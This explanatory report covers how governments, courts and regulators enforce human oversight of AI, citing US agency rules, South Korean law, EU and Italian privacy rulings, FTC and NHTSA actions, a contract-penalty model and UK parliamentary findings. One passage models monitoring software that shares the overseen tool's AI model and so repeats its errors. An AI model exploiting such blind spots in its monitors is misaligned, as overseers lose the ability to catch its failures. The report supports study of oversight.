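US federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices in OMB's memorandum M-25-21. This is the main sanction for the government's own AI. Each agency, rather than a regulator, judges whether it complies, and it answers to OMB.

A waiver lets an agency keep using an AI system without following a required practice. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary.

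The second ground for a waiver could reward poor preparation. For example, two federal benefits agencies might both have staff who cannot properly oversee a screening tool. One kept enough caseworkers to process claims by hand, so it can switch the tool off. The other cut those jobs when it bought the tool, so it has a better case for a waiver because switching the tool off would halt payments. OMB could reduce this problem by making every such waiver temporary and requiring a plan to rebuild the manual process.

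Outsiders will find it hard to tell from what agencies publish how well the rule works. An agency's yearly inventory of AI uses can show that it retired a tool, but it may have done so because the tool was expensive or obsolete rather than because it failed to comply. A declaration that a tool complies is equally hard to interpret, because human oversight only has to be "suitable". M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the error rate that led them to stop or keep a tool, which would be the most informative disclosure.

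The memorandum does not apply to private companies. Mills describes a Senate bill, introduced on 24 September, that would set up an AI Safety Board and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, but its fines are low. The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which applies to companies that disobey such an order, fail to tell users they are dealing with AI when the law requires it, or, if foreign, fail to appoint a required local representative. A developer of high-impact AI that provides no human supervision can therefore be fined for this only if it disobeys an order to provide it.

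The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, until late January 2027 at the earliest, which is reasonable because companies need time to learn a new law. Even after that, the largest fine will be less than most companies would pay one competent overseer for a year, so the ministry's power to stop a service matters far more than the fines.

### What courts and regulators have decided under older law

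Several of the failures that the AI Act targets have already led to rulings under laws that say little or nothing about AI.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber's human review of suspected fraud cases was little more than symbolic, and it treated the resulting decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts as fully automated. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had sued under EU privacy law, with support from a drivers' union and a data-rights group. Uber argued that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases after its software flagged possible fraud. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge, and the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side. The court reached a similar conclusion about Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay.

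The court ordered the companies to explain how the automated decisions worked, with a penalty for each day of delay. In October 2023, the district court held that Uber had not given two drivers enough information and owed €584,000 in accumulated penalties. Daily penalties suit failures of monitoring and oversight because the sum grows until the company complies.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned automated scoring by one company and human review by another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people's ability to repay, and lenders made the final decisions. SCHUFA argued that it therefore decided nothing. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that there would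 otherwise be a gap in protection, since the lender might be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

The SCHUFA test depends on how much weight the score carries in the decision, which is measurable. If a bank refused 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, a court would have good evidence that the score determined the outcome, even if the loan officers were conscientious. The Court imposed no fine because it was interpreting EU law, and it returned the case to Germany.

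In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million over software that rated riders and influenced which shifts they could book. Foodinho had not made sure that the software's results were accurate and fair, and it gave riders no proper way to reach a human or contest a decision. The authority gave the company 60 days to start correcting these faults and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms.

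The authority investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery and the company's system sent him an automatic message deactivating his account. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again found, despite the first fine, that riders lacked proper human intervention, and it banned the further use of their facial data.

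The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI-specific law to enforce, but it can act against unfair business practices. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft. The FTC alleged that the company did not check the system's accuracy before or after installing it, and trained staff poorly. Employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In one five-day period, a single image in the database produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops. No one could have visited all those shops in that time, so a daily count of alerts would have exposed the fault.

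The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company also had to delete the images and the software it had built from them, and to test and monitor any similar system it used later. The settlement imposed no fine. A deletion order is a severe remedy for a company whose main asset is its model, but less severe for a pharmacy.

All these organisations lacked a basic safeguard, such as an accuracy check or a reviewer who listened. With Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, the harder question was whether existing oversight was good enough. The cars already checked that drivers were paying attention, but after an investigation that began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that the checks might not prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree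 with the analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023, adding more warnings through a software update.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. It had found crashes in cars that already had the update, and part of the remedy required owners to switch it on and let drivers easily switch it off. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has checked whether a fix to human oversight worked. NHTSA could do so because it had crash data, having reviewed 956 reported crashes in the original investigation. A regulator of hiring software would have no comparable data, because a wrongful rejection, unlike a crash, leaves no visible evidence.

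A Florida jury later divided the blame in a private lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for his dropped phone instead of supervising the system. In August 2025 the jury held him 67 percent responsible, but it also held Tesla 33 percent responsible because it had designed the system and the driver's role in it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

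### How to prove that oversight did not work

Oversight duties are difficult to enforce because good and bad oversight can look the same from outside. Bauer (2026) makes this point about Article 14 of the AI Act in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. The duty concerns what a person is able to do, but an inspector mostly sees procedure, such as a name on a rota and a training certificate. Bauer adds that the ability tends to decay when the system works well, because the overseer rarely has to use it.

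An authority will find it much easier to prove that oversight was impossible than that it was ineffective. Suppose the housing office said that a caseworker reviewed all 190 unflagged claims each day, but the rota gave her half an hour to do it. She would have less than ten seconds per claim, which is too short to read a tenancy agreement, so the authority would not need to know what she was thinking. If she had five minutes per claim and still approved almost everything, the authority could prove very little from the same records, because most of those claims are sound.

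For that second case, the authority would need a test with known errors, like the ones AESIA recommends, and a pass mark, but the Act provides neither. The Amsterdam court avoided this problem by expecting Uber to show that its reviewers had contributed something. Regulators could similarly ask every deployer for evidence that its overseers catch errors. A lack of evidence would then count against the deployer, whereas today it mostly protects it.

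The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will give some help to people who suffer harm. Bauer notes that it requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when proof is excessively difficult. It covers injury and damaged property, so the tenant who fell ill might be able to use it against the tool's maker. A job applicant rejected by a biased system could not, because the directive does not cover missing out on a job.

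Fines deter less when violations are hard to prove, even if the maximum fine is high. Suppose the housing tool's maker saves €60,000 a year by neglecting its monitoring plan. The maximum fine of €300,000 outweighs a year's saving only if the yearly chance of receiving it is above one in five. At one in twenty, the expected cost is €15,000. An order to take the tool off the market would be a stronger deterrent. If the company's 30 customers each pay €100,000 a year, the order would put €3 million of annual income at risk, ten times the maximum fine.

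### Could a contract penalty do the job?

Bauer's paper proposes that a provider could prove its human oversight is real by promising to pay heavily if a failure occurs, and examines how large a payment the courts would enforce. The model covers contractual penalties, not regulators' fines.

Suppose the housing office hires a company to supply both the tool and the people who oversee it, and a failure would cost the office €100,000. The office will not be able to prove every failure. If it can prove two in three, the company has to promise €150,000 for each proven failure, or the office will lose money on average. In general, the promise $L$ must satisfy

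$$L \ge \frac{v}{\theta_0\,(1-\xi\kappa)}$$

where $v$ is the loss, $\theta_0$ is the chance of proving a failure by independent means, and $\xi\kappa$ is the share of that chance that disappears because the checking software and the tool rely on the same AI model and make the same mistakes. With $\theta_0$ at 0.8 and a sixth of that lost to shared mistakes, the result is the two in three of the example. The promise must also be small enough for the company to afford and for a court to enforce.

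Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a contract penalty far above the actual loss. Since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, English courts will enforce a penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer suggests that keeping human overseers capable could be such an interest, but thinks courts would recognise it only if such penalties already worked in the market, which they can do only if courts enforce large enough ones.

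In a simplified version, half of all contracts need a penalty of 1.5 times the loss and the other half need 2.5 times. Courts allow penalties of up to 1 times the loss if no contract can use the penalty it needs, 2.5 times if half can, and 4 times if all can. If people expect courts to allow 2 times the loss, half the contracts can use the penalty they need, so courts move to 2.5. Every contract can then use the penalty it needs, so courts move to 4. If people expect only 1.4 times, no contract can, and courts fall back to 1.

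Bauer's fuller model has the same kind of tipping point, at 1.77 times the loss for England. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push the market below that point because companies could no longer afford the promises. Restoring the insurance would not bring the market back. In the United States and Austria, the law would limit penalties to compensation from the start.

A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, so whether the conclusions are right depends mainly on the assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. The circular step is the least convincing. In the 2015 judgment, the Supreme Court upheld an £85 parking charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in managing the car park, without first asking whether such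 charges reliably distinguished good operators from bad ones. If a court treated oversight the same way, the reasoning would no longer be circular and the trap need not arise.

The promise also measures oversight only indirectly. If the tool fails in 4 percent of contracts and alert overseers rescue three quarters of those, replacing these overseers with inattentive ones raises the company's expected payments from €1,000 to €4,000 per contract. The increase may well be less than the alert overseers cost, so a company with good software could afford the promise even if its overseers were inattentive.

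The parties can avoid the penalty rule by writing the contract differently, and Bauer accepts that this limits the damage the trap could do. For example, the office might pay a lower basic fee plus a bonus for every month in which the overseers pass a blind test. The bonus is a price, not a penalty, and it pays directly for the ability the office wants. The useful part of the model is the inequality, which applies well beyond contracts. The harder a failure is to prove, the larger the payment has to be to have the same effect.

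### Britain's missing power to stop

An order to stop governs future conduct, so it does not require proof that somebody has broken a rule. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the government lacks this power over the most advanced AI. The committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment, obtain access to models and compel incident reports, and the absence of independent checks on developers' safety claims.

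The committee praises the testing done by Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute is not a regulator and works with developers by agreement. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model before release, or action when the public assessment of the model's safety differs from the company's. If the institute found a dangerous fault the day before a launch, it could tell the developer and the government, but the developer could still launch.

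The gap concerns advanced general-purpose models more than particular uses of AI. In 2024, for example, the UK's data-protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition to record staff attendance. Even so, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the law on AI patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It also objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

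The government has moved towards the committee's view but has not yet adopted its proposals. In September, before the report, AI minister Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to parliamentarians. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must report incidents rapidly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, and AI must serve good ends.

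According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Principles do not give anyone the authority to demand the redacted evidence. A formal reply to the committee's report would normally come within two months, by mid-January 2027.

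Even if Parliament granted a power to stop, it would have limits. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A British order could keep a model from UK customers but could not end its development. It could do even less about models that anyone can download, because copies would already be running on computers unknown to regulators. Because safeguards for "irreversible release" have to work before a model comes out, the committee lists them as a separate gap.
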